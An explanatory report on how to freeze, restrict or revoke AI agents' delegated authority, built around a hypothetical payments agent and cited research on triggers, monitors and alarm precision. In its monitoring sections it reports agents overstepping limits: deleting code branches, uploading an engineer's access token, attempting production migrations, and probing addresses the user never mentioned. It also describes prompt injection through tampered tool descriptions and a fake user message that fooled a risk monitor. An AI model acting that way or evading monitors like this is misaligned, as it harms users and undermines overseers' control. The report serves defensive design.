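# Freezing and revoking the authority of AI agents

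## What it means to freeze or revoke an agent's authority

An AI agent is a software system that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as paying an invoice, editing code or placing an order. It has no right of its own to take these actions. It relies on delegated authority, which means that a person or organisation (the principal) permits it to act on their behalf within certain limits. Freezing, or suspending, that authority stops all or part of it temporarily, and it can later be restored. Revoking it ends the grant permanently, so the agent can act again only under a new one. A principal can also take a milder step by denying a single action, restricting what the agent may do, or escalating a decision to a person.

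A hypothetical company uses an accounts-payable agent to pay its suppliers. The agent pays one approved invoice every two minutes. Invoices average 1,000 euros, and no single payment may exceed 20,000. The agent proves its authority with access tokens, digital passes that each last 60 minutes. Its payments go into a queue, which a second agent, the payment sub-agent, releases to the bank every 15 minutes. At 10:00 an unconfirmed signal suggests that someone has tampered with the suppliers' bank details. While the company checks the signal, the agent commits about 30,000 euros an hour, and could commit 600,000 if every payment were at the limit.

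### Why a valid credential is not enough

*Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci and Lu for the Decentralized Identity Foundation (an industry body), describes delegation as a principal permitting another party to act on its behalf. A delegate can often delegate in turn, which produces a delegation chain, such as the one from the company to the accounts-payable agent to the payment sub-agent. Each party in the chain should pass on only part of the authority it holds, which security engineers call attenuation. The sub-agent's job is to release payments, so it gets no power to add a supplier or approve an invoice.

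Bucci and Lu also distinguish capability, what a system can technically do, from authority, what it has a right to do. Rules and professional norms keep people within their authority, but software will use its full capability unless somebody has built a check to limit it.

Such a check usually relies on a credential, such as a token. The token shows that the company granted the agent authority and that the grant has not expired, but it contains no information about the supplier file. A token that the agent received at 9:55 stays valid until 10:55. If the bank's interface checks only the token, it will accept every payment in that hour, including any to a fraudster's account.

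*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose owner evaluated and authorised it on certain assumptions about volatility and liquidity. A severe market disruption then breaks those assumptions, although the agent's model, strategy, tools and credentials have not changed. The old test results are still genuine, but they no longer apply to the current market. The agent's authority might reasonably shrink to taking smaller positions, making only trades that a human approves, or only giving recommendations.

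The same gap can appear within a single task. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may still have permission to call an operation named "bind_policy" after the decision to bind a particular case has become invalid. The problem can also start higher up a chain of agents. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026), which models authorisation for such chains, considers an attacker who compromises an agent after it has delegated its work. The agents below it still hold valid credentials, so a service that checks only those will let them continue.

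### The ceiling and the authority beneath it

Khan and Syed deal with this by keeping two sets of actions apart. The authority ceiling, D, contains everything an agent may ever do under a grant. The effective authority, E(t), contains what the agent may do at time t. One rule ties them together:

E(t) ⊆ D

Effective authority always lies within the ceiling. It can shrink, vanish and grow back, but it can never grow past D.

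In a chain, the ceiling depends on every grant along the way. If the company grants the accounts-payable agent the set of actions C₁, and that agent grants its sub-agent the set C₂, then the sub-agent's ceiling lies within both: D ⊆ C₁ ∩ C₂. No agent can pass on a power that it lacks. Effective authority then takes the form

E(t) = D ∩ M(t) ∩ K(t)

where M(t) is the set of actions that remain open under the current containment mode (Khan and Syed use three modes: normal, restricted and "jail"), and K(t) is the set that policy permits, given the reported condition of the agent and of the agents above it. Intersection can only remove actions. So no security report, however mistaken, can hand the agent something outside D. A report can still err the other way and leave in E(t) an action that ought to have gone.

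In Khan and Syed's worked example, a user delegates to agent A, A to B, and B to C, whose ceiling on some resource is {read, write}. A monitor then reports that A's security has degraded. Under a policy that makes A's condition matter for writing but not for reading, C's effective authority drops to {read}, while its credentials and ceiling stay the same. A stricter policy would remove read access too, and a laxer one would change nothing. Khan and Syed worked these cases out on paper and did not measure a running system. Their model also leaves the hardest choice to the policy's writer, who must decide which conditions should matter for which actions.

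For the accounts-payable agent, D might be {read invoices, read supplier records, pay approved invoices of up to 20,000 euros each}. At 9:59 the agent's effective authority equals the ceiling. After 10:00 the company could cut it to the first two items. Shajari treats authority as having several dimensions, such as amounts, resources and required approvals, so a single change can narrow one and widen another. For example, if the company halves the payment limit but lets the agent pay in a second currency, neither the old authority nor the new one is simply smaller than the other.

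### Five responses

| Response | What it stops | How long it lasts | Way back | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | One requested action; other authority stays as it was | That request only | None needed; a new request gets a new decision | One payment fails and the agent moves on to the next invoice |
| Restrict | Some kinds or sizes of action | Until the principal or a policy widens effective authority again | Widening under the same grant | The limit falls from 20,000 to 500 euros |
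| Escalate | One action, which waits | Until a named person or higher authority decides | The decision, for or against | The finance manager telephones the supplier before the payment goes out |
| Freeze (suspend) | All or part of the agent's authority | For a time, usually pending an investigation | Lifting the freeze; the grant survives | All payments stop until someone has checked the supplier file |
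| Revoke | The whole grant | For good | None; the principal must make a new grant | The agent loses its payment role, and any successor starts afresh |

A denial leaves D unchanged and changes E(t) only for the refused action. A restriction makes E(t) smaller. A complete freeze empties it, so that E(t) = ∅ while D remains. Khan and Syed note that a freeze need not involve deleting any credential. Revocation removes D itself, and because E(t) must lie within D, no authority is left to reactivate.

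There is no sharp line between a restriction and a partial freeze. Freezing the agent's payments and restricting it to reading give the same E(t). They differ mostly in what people expect to happen next. A freeze commits somebody to deciding whether to restore the stopped part, while a restriction can continue indefinitely as an ordinary working arrangement.

Bucci and Lu distinguish escalation, in which the automated process pauses and sends an uncertain case to a person, from interruption, in which a person halts a process that would otherwise have continued. A company needs both, because the agent may not flag an altered account number. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), defines an approval as an explicit confirmation that either permits a sensitive operation or expands the grant. If the finance manager approves a payment of 15,000 euros, the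 agent's ceiling stays the same, but approving 25,000 raises it. The manager needs the authority to raise the ceiling before approving the larger payment.

Standards for digital credentials already distinguish suspension, which is temporary, from revocation, which is permanent. *Bitstring Status List v1.0*, a World Wide Web Consortium specification by Longley, Sporny and Steele, lists them as separate kinds of status. *Token Status List (TSL)* (2026), a draft from the IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is meant to let services check whether an issuer has invalidated a token or only suspended it. These lists only publish the status, so a service that never checks them will keep accepting a suspended or revoked token.

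*Delegation Rights* (2026), which covers agents that act inside a person's online accounts, argues that the user should be able to end an agent's authority without closing the account. It also argues that revocation should invalidate active credentials and stop pending automated work. In *Faramesh* (2026), a proposed control layer for agents, revoking a permit blocks every later attempt to use it but leaves completed actions as they are. None of the five responses can undo a completed action, such as a transfer to the wrong account at 9:45.

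### From a decision to a blocked payment

In most designs, a decision point determines whether an action may go ahead, and an enforcement point allows or blocks it. *Zero Trust Architecture*, a 2020 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the decision point into a policy engine, which grants, denies or revokes access, and a policy administrator, which carries out those decisions by signalling the enforcement point to open or close the connection. If the engine revokes an earlier approval, the administrator signals the enforcement point to close the connection.

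Suppose that at 10:02 the payment sub-agent asks the bank's interface to pay 1,000 euros. Under Khan and Syed's procedure the request would go through six steps:

1. The enforcement point, which sits in front of the bank's interface, intercepts the request. The decision point verifies who is asking and along which delegation chain.
2. The decision point checks that the payment lies within D. It does: the invoice has its approval and is for less than 20,000 euros.
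3. It selects the agents further up the chain whose condition matters for this action. For payments, the company's policy names the accounts-payable agent.
4. It reads the latest accepted records, among them the 10:00 signal. If a required record is missing, out of date or impossible to verify, the answer is a denial.
5. It applies the restrictions that follow from those records. The company's policy forbids payments while the supplier file is in doubt, so the answer is again a denial.
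6. The enforcement point blocks the payment. A permit would have covered this one request, and the next payment would have needed its own.

None of this depends on the language model's output, which matters because whoever altered the supplier file may also have planted text that leads the agent to conclude that nothing is wrong.

The decision point can act only on the records that have reached it, so a signal that arrives at 10:00 but takes three minutes to register cannot stop a payment at 10:02. Khan and Syed do not claim to cancel operations already in progress, and Bucci and Lu call the race between revoking a delegation and using it unavoidable. Denying by default is also risky, since a broken monitor would halt the company's payments as surely as a fraud would. All six steps also assume that the request passes through an enforcement point. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong,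 2026) cites a 2026 measurement of 7,973 live servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting the two. About 41 per cent exposed tools with no authentication. A server that does not authenticate its callers cannot, on its own, freeze one agent without affecting the rest.

Authorisation is deciding, before an action, whether it may happen. Incident response is detecting, containing, investigating and recovering from something that has gone wrong. The 10:00 signal concerns both, because it changes the decision on the next payment request and may be the first sign of a fraud that somebody has to investigate. Whether the freeze should belong to authorisation or incident response is an open question.

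### What agents inherit and what they add

The idea that permission can lapse during use is more than twenty years old. In the access matrix, the model that has dominated the field since the 1970s, a right allows repeated access until someone explicitly revokes it. In *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004), Park and Sandhu objected that systems built this way check once, at the start, and then let access persist. In their alternative, usage control, the system also keeps re-evaluating the decision during use and may revoke access. It can test conditions such as the system's own security status, for example "normal", "high alert" or "under attack". They gave continued checking of revocation status as an example of an ongoing decision, and remarked that systems rarely implemented it. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) sums up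 the additions as continuity, which is this rechecking, and mutability, which means that actions can change the facts on which later decisions rest. A daily payment budget that falls with each invoice would be mutable in this sense.

Zero trust applies a similar idea to whole networks. Older designs guarded the perimeter and trusted whatever was inside it, which NIST compares to an airport where everyone past the security checkpoint is trusted. Zero trust designs assume that an attacker is already inside the network. They place checks as close as possible to each resource and don't treat one successful login as proof that later requests are valid. But zero trust is less strict than its name suggests. NIST's version grants access session by session and allows the evaluation of trust to have happened only "sometime recently", so an agent that pays every two minutes can do a fair amount of damage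 before it is evaluated again.

Both traditions assumed that the software making the requests would behave as its designers had specified. An agent chooses its requests as it runs, which is why Wei and Xiong describe it as a subject that writes its own program. It also lacks the restraints that make delegating to people tolerable. A clerk who notices that forty suppliers have changed banks overnight may stop and ask, whatever the procedure says. Shajari argues that organisations cannot count on an agent to limit itself like this, and that it has no career or professional standing to lose.

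Agents' speed makes this worse. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper for NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) expect agents to greatly increase the scale and range of automated actions. They ask, but do not yet answer, whether authorisation policies can change dynamically when an agent's context does. Even the accounts-payable agent, which is slow for software, will have made about fifteen more payments by the time a finance manager comes out of a half-hour meeting at 10:30.

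Sub-agents increase the number of agents that hold authority. Bucci and Lu warn that software can redelegate authority too fast for anyone to supervise by hand. Limits set for each agent also don't combine the way a principal might expect. Wei and Xiong observe that two agents that may each make one purchase will make two in total. If the accounts-payable agent started a second payment sub-agent with the same 20,000-euro limit, each payment would stay within that limit, but the hourly total could double.

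Some work also continues after the session that started it ends. Zhou and Zhang describe delegated agents that keep running after the parent agent has changed its plan, and retries that repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. Even if the company shut down the accounts-payable agent at 10:00, the payments already in the queue would still be there for the sub-agent's next release.

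## Choosing what triggers a freeze

In the accounts-payable example, the warning at 10:00 concerned the supplier file. A similar warning could have come from the agent's sign-in records, a daily spending total, or a supplier calling to ask where the money went. These sources differ in speed and in how often they are wrong, and an attacker can fake some of them much more easily than others.

### What a trigger can observe

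| What the trigger observes | In the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity risk | Someone uses the agent's token from an unknown network | A thief who behaves just like the agent goes unnoticed |
| Unusual behaviour | The agent opens payroll files for the first time | New but legitimate work looks the same |
| A spent budget | The day's payments pass 300,000 euros | Harm below the limit gets through |
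| A failed safeguard | The service that matches account numbers to supplier names stops responding | A brief fault halts honest work |
| A withdrawn approval | The finance manager retracts approval of an invoice | Somebody has to notice the problem and retract |
| Changed surroundings | Forty suppliers' bank details change overnight | Somebody has to have foreseen that the change matters |
| A human report | A supplier complains of a missing payment | The money has often gone by then |

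A spent budget, a failed safeguard and a withdrawn approval are state conditions, and the company can look up whether each has occurred. Unusual behaviour and most identity risks are risk signals. They suggest a compromise but don't confirm one, so the company has to decide how likely a compromise must be to justify a freeze.

Budgets can catch fraud that checks on individual payments miss. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) points out that a series of small transfers, each below a regulatory threshold, can add up to fraud. If a thief splits 60,000 euros into sixty ordinary-looking invoices of 1,000 euros, a rule that checks each invoice separately passes them all. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage computer clusters, therefore gives each agent and session budgets for tool calls, changes per period, model usage and spending. Its circuit breaker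 stops the agent and calls a person when the agent repeatedly fails to repair the same object, when policy repeatedly refuses its requests, or when a change does not improve the problem that prompted it. Approvals also expire, so a state condition can fail without anyone withdrawing an approval.

For robots, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) adds timeouts, retry counts, changes in the environment, human overrides and failed postconditions (results that should hold after an action but don't).

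Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses an accumulated trigger in its coding agent, Claude Code. In "auto mode", a classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the agent goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic also keeps an internal log of agent misbehaviour, and describes cases in which agents deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster, and attempted migrations on a production database. None of these cases required an attacker, and a trigger based only on stolen credentials would have missed them all.

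People are good at noticing a missing payment but poor at monitoring full-time. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their routine approval prompts. They caught it 13.6 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for the classifier. Their rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier. Still, the decline within a session is a reason not to rely on someone who reviews approval prompts all day to raise the alarm.

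### The detections in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft Entra, a widely used service for managing identities and sign-ins, builds a baseline of each agent's normal activity and flags departures from it. In May 2026 Microsoft listed six detections for agents:

| Detection | What sets it off |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent targets resources that it does not usually use |
| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual |
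| Failed access attempt | The agent tries and fails to reach something it has no authorisation for |
| Sign-in by risky user | The agent signs in on behalf of a person whose own account is under suspicion |
| Confirmed compromised | An administrator confirms that someone has compromised the agent |
| Threat intelligence | The agent's activity matches known attack patterns |

All six are "offline" detections, meaning Entra makes them after the event, not during the sign-in. An administrator can then confirm the compromise, which raises the agent's risk level to high, or disable the agent. The administrator can also clear the flag by choosing "confirm safe", which tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity in future, or "dismiss", which clears the current risk but leaves detection of the same pattern on.

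Each detection contributes to a risk level of low, medium or high, and a separate access policy determines whether that level blocks the agent. Microsoft's *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents* warns that without such a policy, a compromised agent can keep accessing resources indefinitely after the system has flagged it. Some agents also have user-like accounts with mailboxes and calendars, which a policy covering "all agent identities" does not include.

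The list mostly covers identity and access. In the accounts-payable example, the agent signs in at its normal rate, reads its normal supplier file and pays through its normal channel. Only the account numbers in the file are wrong. Entra's behavioural detections could all fail to fire while the agent pays a fraudster, so the company would need a trigger that monitors the file.

### Deriving authority from evidence

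Watching the surroundings raises the question of which changes matter. Shajari answers it by recording what each part of an agent's authority rests on. The method, Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA), works in five steps:

1. Monitors, tests and reviewers supply evidence, such as the result of an evaluation.
2. The system checks that each item is valid, for example that it is authentic and has not expired.
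3. It checks that the item is applicable, meaning that present conditions match those under which the evidence can support a conclusion.
4. Evidence that passes both checks supports claims, such as "this agent can trade safely on its own".
5. A policy turns the supported claims into effective authority, always within the ceiling.

Let X(t) stand for the current state of the agent and its surroundings. An item of evidence e counts only if

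Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, X(t)).

If D is again the ceiling, V(t) the evidence that counts, Q(t) the claims it supports and P the policy, then effective authority is

E(t) = F(D, X(t), V(t), Q(t), P).

X(t) also appears on its own because a policy can react directly to a fact, such as a broken safeguard, without using evidence and claims.

Shajari tested the method in a prototype built on an open-source trading project with a simulated broker. The principal's ceiling was 30,000 dollars an order, and policy allowed the agent to place live orders of up to 10,000 dollars while the market stayed in the condition under which the agent had passed its evaluation. Shajari then changed only the market condition, to an unfamiliar one, so the evaluation was still valid but no longer applied. Without support for the claim that the agent could trade safely on its own, the order limit fell to 1,000 dollars,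 live trading ended, and the agent could only propose simulated orders for a person to approve. The agent regained its earlier authority when the market returned to its earlier condition.

Other tests varied one element at a time. Replacing the model reduced the agent's authority because the old evaluation concerned a different model. Changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect because nothing depended on it. Given the same evidence, a cautious policy cut the maximum order to 1,000 dollars and ended live trading, while a more tolerant one allowed live orders of up to 5,000 dollars. The agent's authority therefore depends on the principal's tolerance for risk as well as on which claims the evidence still supports.

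Withdrawing an approval can block a single action without reducing the agent's overall authority. Shajari describes an agent with a $10,000 limit and compliance clearance for one $8,000 order. If the compliance officer withdraws the clearance, the policy denies that order and leaves the limit unchanged. The prototype does not yet force a second check if the clearance is withdrawn after the order has received permission. It forces one only when the agent's effective authority changes, which it tracks with an authority epoch.

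The trading tests show that the mechanism follows its rules, but they give little evidence of how well it would detect trouble. Shajari wrote both the framework and the 48 scenario tests, and the tests fed each change straight into the system, so no monitor had to detect a market shift or decide when it had begun. The links between evidence and authority came from a hand-written profile. If its writer forgets a link, a relevant change will leave the agent's authority untouched, just as the change to the dashboard theme did. Shajari also did not compare ACCA with a well-designed conventional system. A rule that cuts the limit to 1,000 dollars when volatility passes a certain level would have given the same result in the market test. ACCA's advantage, if it has one, should appear where many permissions depend on many evaluations and nobody can keep all such rules up to date by hand.

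### Mandatory gates and weighted scores

An organisation with several triggers needs a rule for combining them. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, compares two. Under the first, each safety condition is a mandatory gate g that returns 1 (passed), 0 (failed) or ⊥ (unknown). The system permits an action only if its workflow has selected "act" as the next step and every applicable gate has passed:

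Permit = [next step = act] ∧ [g = 1 for every applicable gate g].

The second rule adds up risk signals mᵢ with weights wᵢ and permits the action if the total stays below a threshold τ:

Permit = 1 if Σ wᵢmᵢ < τ, and 0 otherwise.

With a weighted score, a low value for one signal can offset a high value for another. Zabolotnii gives an example from a vendor's documentation, in which three signals have weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and the threshold is 0.6. A message that is 85 per cent likely to be asking for someone's credentials scores 0.45 × 0.85 ≈ 0.38 if nothing else looks wrong, so it goes through. No single signal can reach the threshold, however certain it is, and the two with the lowest weights can add up to only 0.55.

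Zabolotnii then ran both rules on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposed to write a file. Half contained a fault, such as a hidden password or a path outside the permitted folder, and half were harmless counterparts. The vendor's settings let through 56 of the 63 faults that called for an outright block, and the gates let through none.

That result depends on the score's threshold, τ. With τ set to 0.05, the score made the same decision as the gates in every case, and Zabolotnii proves why. The proof assumes that each signal is either 0 or 1, that both rules read the same signals, and that each signal fires alone in at least one case. If τ is no greater than the smallest weight, any one signal is enough to refuse an action, just as with gates. If τ is greater than some signal's weight, the score allows an action that the gates refuse when only that signal fires. The two rules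 therefore agree on every case if and only if 0 < τ ≤ min wᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of signal i. A score that meets this condition can no longer trade one danger off against another.

Neither rule makes up for a missing detector. Zabolotnii had a model from another company write 124 further cases without seeing the gates. The gates and the tuned score admitted the same 35 of the 79 faults. After setting aside test errors and faults outside the detectors' stated scope, Zabolotnii counted 16 misses out of 62.

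Gates also produce false alarms, which add up when any one gate can block an action. This experiment barely shows the problem because its signals are clean yes-or-no values. Seven independent detectors that each err on 1 per cent of harmless actions will together stop nearly 7 per cent of them. Gates therefore suit state conditions, which the company can look up, such as whether the account-matching service is running. A noisy estimate that the agent is "behaving oddly" is better used to choose which cases to examine more closely. Zabolotnii gives such soft measures a similar role, letting them influence what happens next but never excuse a failed gate.

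### Limits on accumulated risk

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) bases an agent's budget partly on the user's request and partly on past runs. Before a task begins, a language model extracts explicit limits from the request, such as a permitted recipient, a maximum per transfer or a total number of emails. It also matches the request to a category of similar tasks. Harmless past runs in that category provide a list of expected tools, along with thresholds for tool calls, calls that change data or contact outsiders, and tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Each threshold is the 95th percentile of those runs.

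During the task, code with no language model in it checks every call. It blocks a call that breaks an explicit limit or uses an unexpected tool. If a call would cross one of the three thresholds, the code holds it, prompts the agent to reconsider, and multiplies that threshold by 1.5. A threshold of 40 calls becomes 60, then 90, then 135.

Du and colleagues measured how often attackers succeeded when they planted instructions in the material that an agent read, and how often the agent still finished its real task:

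| Benchmark | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, RATION | Tasks finished under attack, no defence | Tasks finished under attack, RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 65.7% | 69.1% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 55.1% | 57.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 58.2% | 76.9% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 47.5% | 59.0% |

The explicit limits provided most of the protection. On AgentDyn, they alone cut attack success from 53.7 to 9.1 per cent. Adding the tool list lowered it to 5.9 per cent, and adding the accumulated thresholds lowered it to 1.4 per cent. The thresholds also reduced the share of tasks finished under attack from 63.6 to 57.3 per cent. In the telecom part of DTap, they did not lower attack success.

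The case for counting accumulated actions is stronger when nobody is attacking, because an agent can take steps that each look reasonable but are unreasonable in total. In one test, a requested web page returned a "not found" error, and undefended agents often responded by probing other addresses that the user had never mentioned. Ten of the twelve undefended runs became unsafe, compared with three under the best rival defence and none under RATION, though twelve tasks is a small sample.

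As triggers for a freeze, the percentile thresholds have two drawbacks. They rise each time the agent crosses them, so a hijacked agent that keeps insisting can go further before it crosses them again. They also inevitably catch ordinary work. If new runs resemble the old ones, about 5 per cent of harmless runs will cross any given threshold, and between 5 and 15 per cent will cross at least one of the three. For a company with 10,000 runs a day, that means 500 to 1,500 interruptions a day. Automatic requests to reconsider can be issued that often, but freezes that a person must lift would take too much work.

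Attackers who knew how RATION worked succeeded more often, in up to 15.7 per cent of the telecom tasks, mostly by altering the descriptions of tools, which RATION trusts. In one case the agent made the correct call to look up a bill of 75.89 dollars, then followed a planted rule and told the user the bill was 80 dollars. Counting tool calls would not have revealed the false answer. After Du and colleagues protected the descriptions, the attackers' success rate fell to 1.2 per cent.

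### How many alarms are real

Suppose 10 of the company's 10,000 daily runs are harmful. A detector catches 95 per cent of harmful runs and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others. On an average day it flags 9.5 harmful runs and 99.9 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real, called precision, is

(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.087,

or about 9 in 100. The detector is rarely wrong about any given harmless run, but there are 999 harmless runs for every harmful one.

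A second detector of the same quality can help or hurt, depending on how the company combines the two:

| Rule | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Harmful runs missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% | 0.5 |
| Either of two, independent | 9.98 | 198.8 | 5% | 0.03 |
| Both of two, independent | 9.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 1.0 |
| Both of two, with the second repeating 30% of the first's false alarms | 9.0 | 30.0 | 23% | 1.0 |

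Requiring both detectors to fire raises precision from about 9% to 90%, but it also increases missed harmful runs from one every two days to one a day.

Measured detectors fall well short of the one in this example. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of the test samples. In its experiments, one detector ranked a random attacked run above a random harmless one 88 per cent of the time. With attacks in 2 per cent of runs, it produced 12.2 false alarms for every real one. At the example's rate of one in a thousand, the same formula gives about 250 false alarms per real one. Changing only the mix of easy and difficult harmless runs moved the detector's precision (the share of its alarms that were real) from 3.9 to 11.7 per cent at the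 2 per cent rate.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) shows that a detector's precision can be much higher on a test set made up mostly of failures than on runs where failures are rare. Precision was at least 97 per cent when 87 per cent of runs were failures, but expected precision fell to 25 per cent at a failure rate of 5 per cent and to 6 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. The paper recommends setting the threshold according to how many alarms the operations team can handle.

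A good threshold can also go out of date. *CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for agents that operate computers, found that a calibrated monitor remained informative when a stronger model took over the planning, but its false-alarm rate tripled. In the example above, a rise from 1 to 3 per cent would cut precision from 9 to about 3 in 100. Operators should therefore recalibrate the alarms, as well as re-evaluate the agent, when they change the model.

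The 90-in-100 figure assumes that the two detectors' false alarms are independent. This is doubtful, because detectors that read the same log will often flag the same unusual but legitimate task, such as the first payment run after the company buys a competitor. If the second detector repeats 30 per cent of the first one's false alarms, as in the table's last row, precision drops to 23 in 100. If it repeats 10 per cent, precision is about 47 in 100.

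*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) found that alarms cluster. Its monitor flagged 5 per cent of harmless control calls. If those flags had been independent, about 69 per cent of episodes would have had at least one, but only 59 per cent did, because flags tended to fall in the same episodes. A second alarm from the same monitor in the same run is therefore weaker confirmation than an independent alarm would be. The rate per call can also mislead, since a company that froze an agent at its first flag would have stopped more than half of these episodes.

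The same study tried halting an episode only when two quite different monitors both flagged it, a probe of the model's internal activity and a check of the text. At thresholds strict enough to halt few innocent episodes, the text check missed most information leaks, so requiring agreement missed leaks that the probe alone would have caught.

Claude Code's classifier shows the trade-off between false alarms and missed actions in a working product. It has two stages, and the second re-examines what the first has flagged. According to Anthropic figures summarised by the blog gu-log (2026), the second stage cut the false-alarm rate on 10,000 real tool calls from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent, but raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent, measured on 52 real examples. If 10 in every 10,000 actions were harmful, those rates would raise the share of alarms that were correct from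 about 1 per cent to about 17 per cent, so more than four in five alarms would still be false.

Before relying on two detectors being independent, a company can test this on its own records. It takes a sample of runs that reviewers have found harmless, counts how often each detector fires, and multiplies the two rates. The result is how often both would fire on the same run if they were independent, which it compares with how often both did. If each detector fires on 1 per cent of runs, independence predicts that both will fire on one run in 10,000. If both fire on thirty in 10,000, the table's last row is the realistic one. The company should repeat the count on known harmful runs, since detectors that catch different attacks will rarely both fire, even when each is good.

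### Missing, stale and forged signals

A silent monitor may have nothing to report, or it may have broken. To tell which, the company can have each monitor send a dated message at fixed intervals even when all is well, and treat the monitor's status as unknown if a message is overdue. Like Khan and Syed's procedure, Zabolotnii's gates block the action when the status is unknown. A policy may skip a gate only if it records why the gate does not apply. Shajari has a service refuse an action, or request a completely new decision, if the service cannot confirm that its information is recent enough.

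"Recent enough" also needs a number. If the accounts-payable agent may rely on a reading up to five minutes old, it can make two or three payments after the supplier file has changed. A tighter limit reduces the opportunity for fraud but makes accidental stoppages more likely. If the agent needs seven independent monitors and each works 99.9 per cent of the time, it will be idle for about ten minutes a day, which hardly matters for invoices. Zabolotnii warns that where a stoppage delays medical care, blocking by default can itself cause harm, and the organisation needs a safe fallback and someone responsible for it.

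A freshness rule doesn't help with a change that nobody is monitoring. If the company never checks the supplier file, every required message can arrive on time while the agent pays the wrong accounts.

Anyone allowed to send signals has some power over the agent. Shajari does not let an agent vouch for its own evidence, although independently kept records of its behaviour may count. Zabolotnii lets low confidence reduce an agent's autonomy but does not let high confidence waive an independent check. On this principle, the company could accept warnings from the bank, its suppliers, its monitors and even the agent, but accept an all-clear only from the finance or security team. It would still have to verify each sender and limit what each can report on. For example, a supplier can credibly report that it hasn't been paid, but it has no standing to report on payments to anyone else.

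Attackers have reasons both to trigger a freeze and to prevent one. Zabolotnii cites a deployment that halted any tool call that a language-model monitor scored 3 or higher out of 10 for risk. The monitor read text that an attacker could write to. When the developers inserted a fake user message into that text, the mean score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and 12 of 30 runs scored below the threshold.

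Other attackers want to trigger a freeze. Shajari describes an authority-denial attack, in which someone repeatedly provokes evidence that seems to count against a legitimate agent, so that it keeps losing its authority. For example, a few emails claiming that suppliers' bank details were false might be enough to hold up a day's payments by the accounts-payable agent. Shajari proposes acting immediately on strong proof of tampering, such as a failed cryptographic check, while requiring corroboration of ambiguous behaviour and limiting the effect to the tasks concerned. Nobody has yet tested these measures against an attacker.

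If a freeze requires two signals, a saboteur who wants to halt the agent must forge both, but a thief who wants it to keep paying can prevent the freeze by suppressing just one. If either signal is enough to trigger a freeze, the saboteur needs to forge only one and the thief must suppress both.

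## Choosing between denial, escalation, suspension and revocation

In the last example, only about 9 in 100 of a good detector's alarms were real, because harmful runs are rare. The company still has to respond to every alarm. The right response depends on how likely the alarm is to be real, how much harm would follow, whether that harm is reversible, and how much damage a mistaken stop would do.

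### The cost threshold

Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, H the harm that a stop would prevent, and C the cost of stopping the agent by mistake. If the company does nothing, it expects to lose pH. If it stops the agent, it expects to lose (1 − p)C. Stopping is cheaper when pH > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p > C / (H + C).

Suppose the fraud would cost 20,000 euros. A mistaken suspension would cost 500 euros in staff time and late fees. A mistaken revocation would cost 5,000 euros, because the company would have to set up and test a new grant.

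| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Beats doing nothing when p exceeds | Expected loss at p = 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | n/a | 1,800 euros |
| Suspend | 500 euros | 2.4% | 455 euros |
| Revoke | 5,000 euros | 20% | 4,550 euros |

An alarm with a 9 per cent chance of being real therefore justifies suspension but not revocation. If each of the detector's 9.5 real alarms a day signals an incident that would have cost 20,000 euros, suspending on every alarm prevents 190,000 euros of harm a day and wastes about 50,000 on false alarms. Revoking on every alarm wastes about 500,000.

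The 20 per cent figure compares revocation only with doing nothing. If suspension would prevent the same harm, revocation is never the better choice, however certain the company is that the attack is real. To compare a stronger response with a weaker one, the company should use the extra cost and the extra harm prevented. Suppose suspension would prevent only 14,000 of the 20,000 euros of harm, because the attacker could carry on once the company lifted it. Revocation then prevents 6,000 euros more harm and costs 4,500 euros more if the alarm is mistaken, so it is the better choice when the probability of a real attack is above 4,500/(4,500 + 6,000), or about 43 per cent.

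The same comparison shows when a restriction is enough. Suppose the company caps payments at 500 euros each and 5,000 a day, which prevents 15,000 euros of the harm but costs 100 euros if no intervention was needed. The restriction is better than doing nothing when the probability that intervention is needed is above 0.7 per cent. A suspension that prevents the full 20,000 euros of harm is better than the restriction when that probability is above 7.4 per cent.

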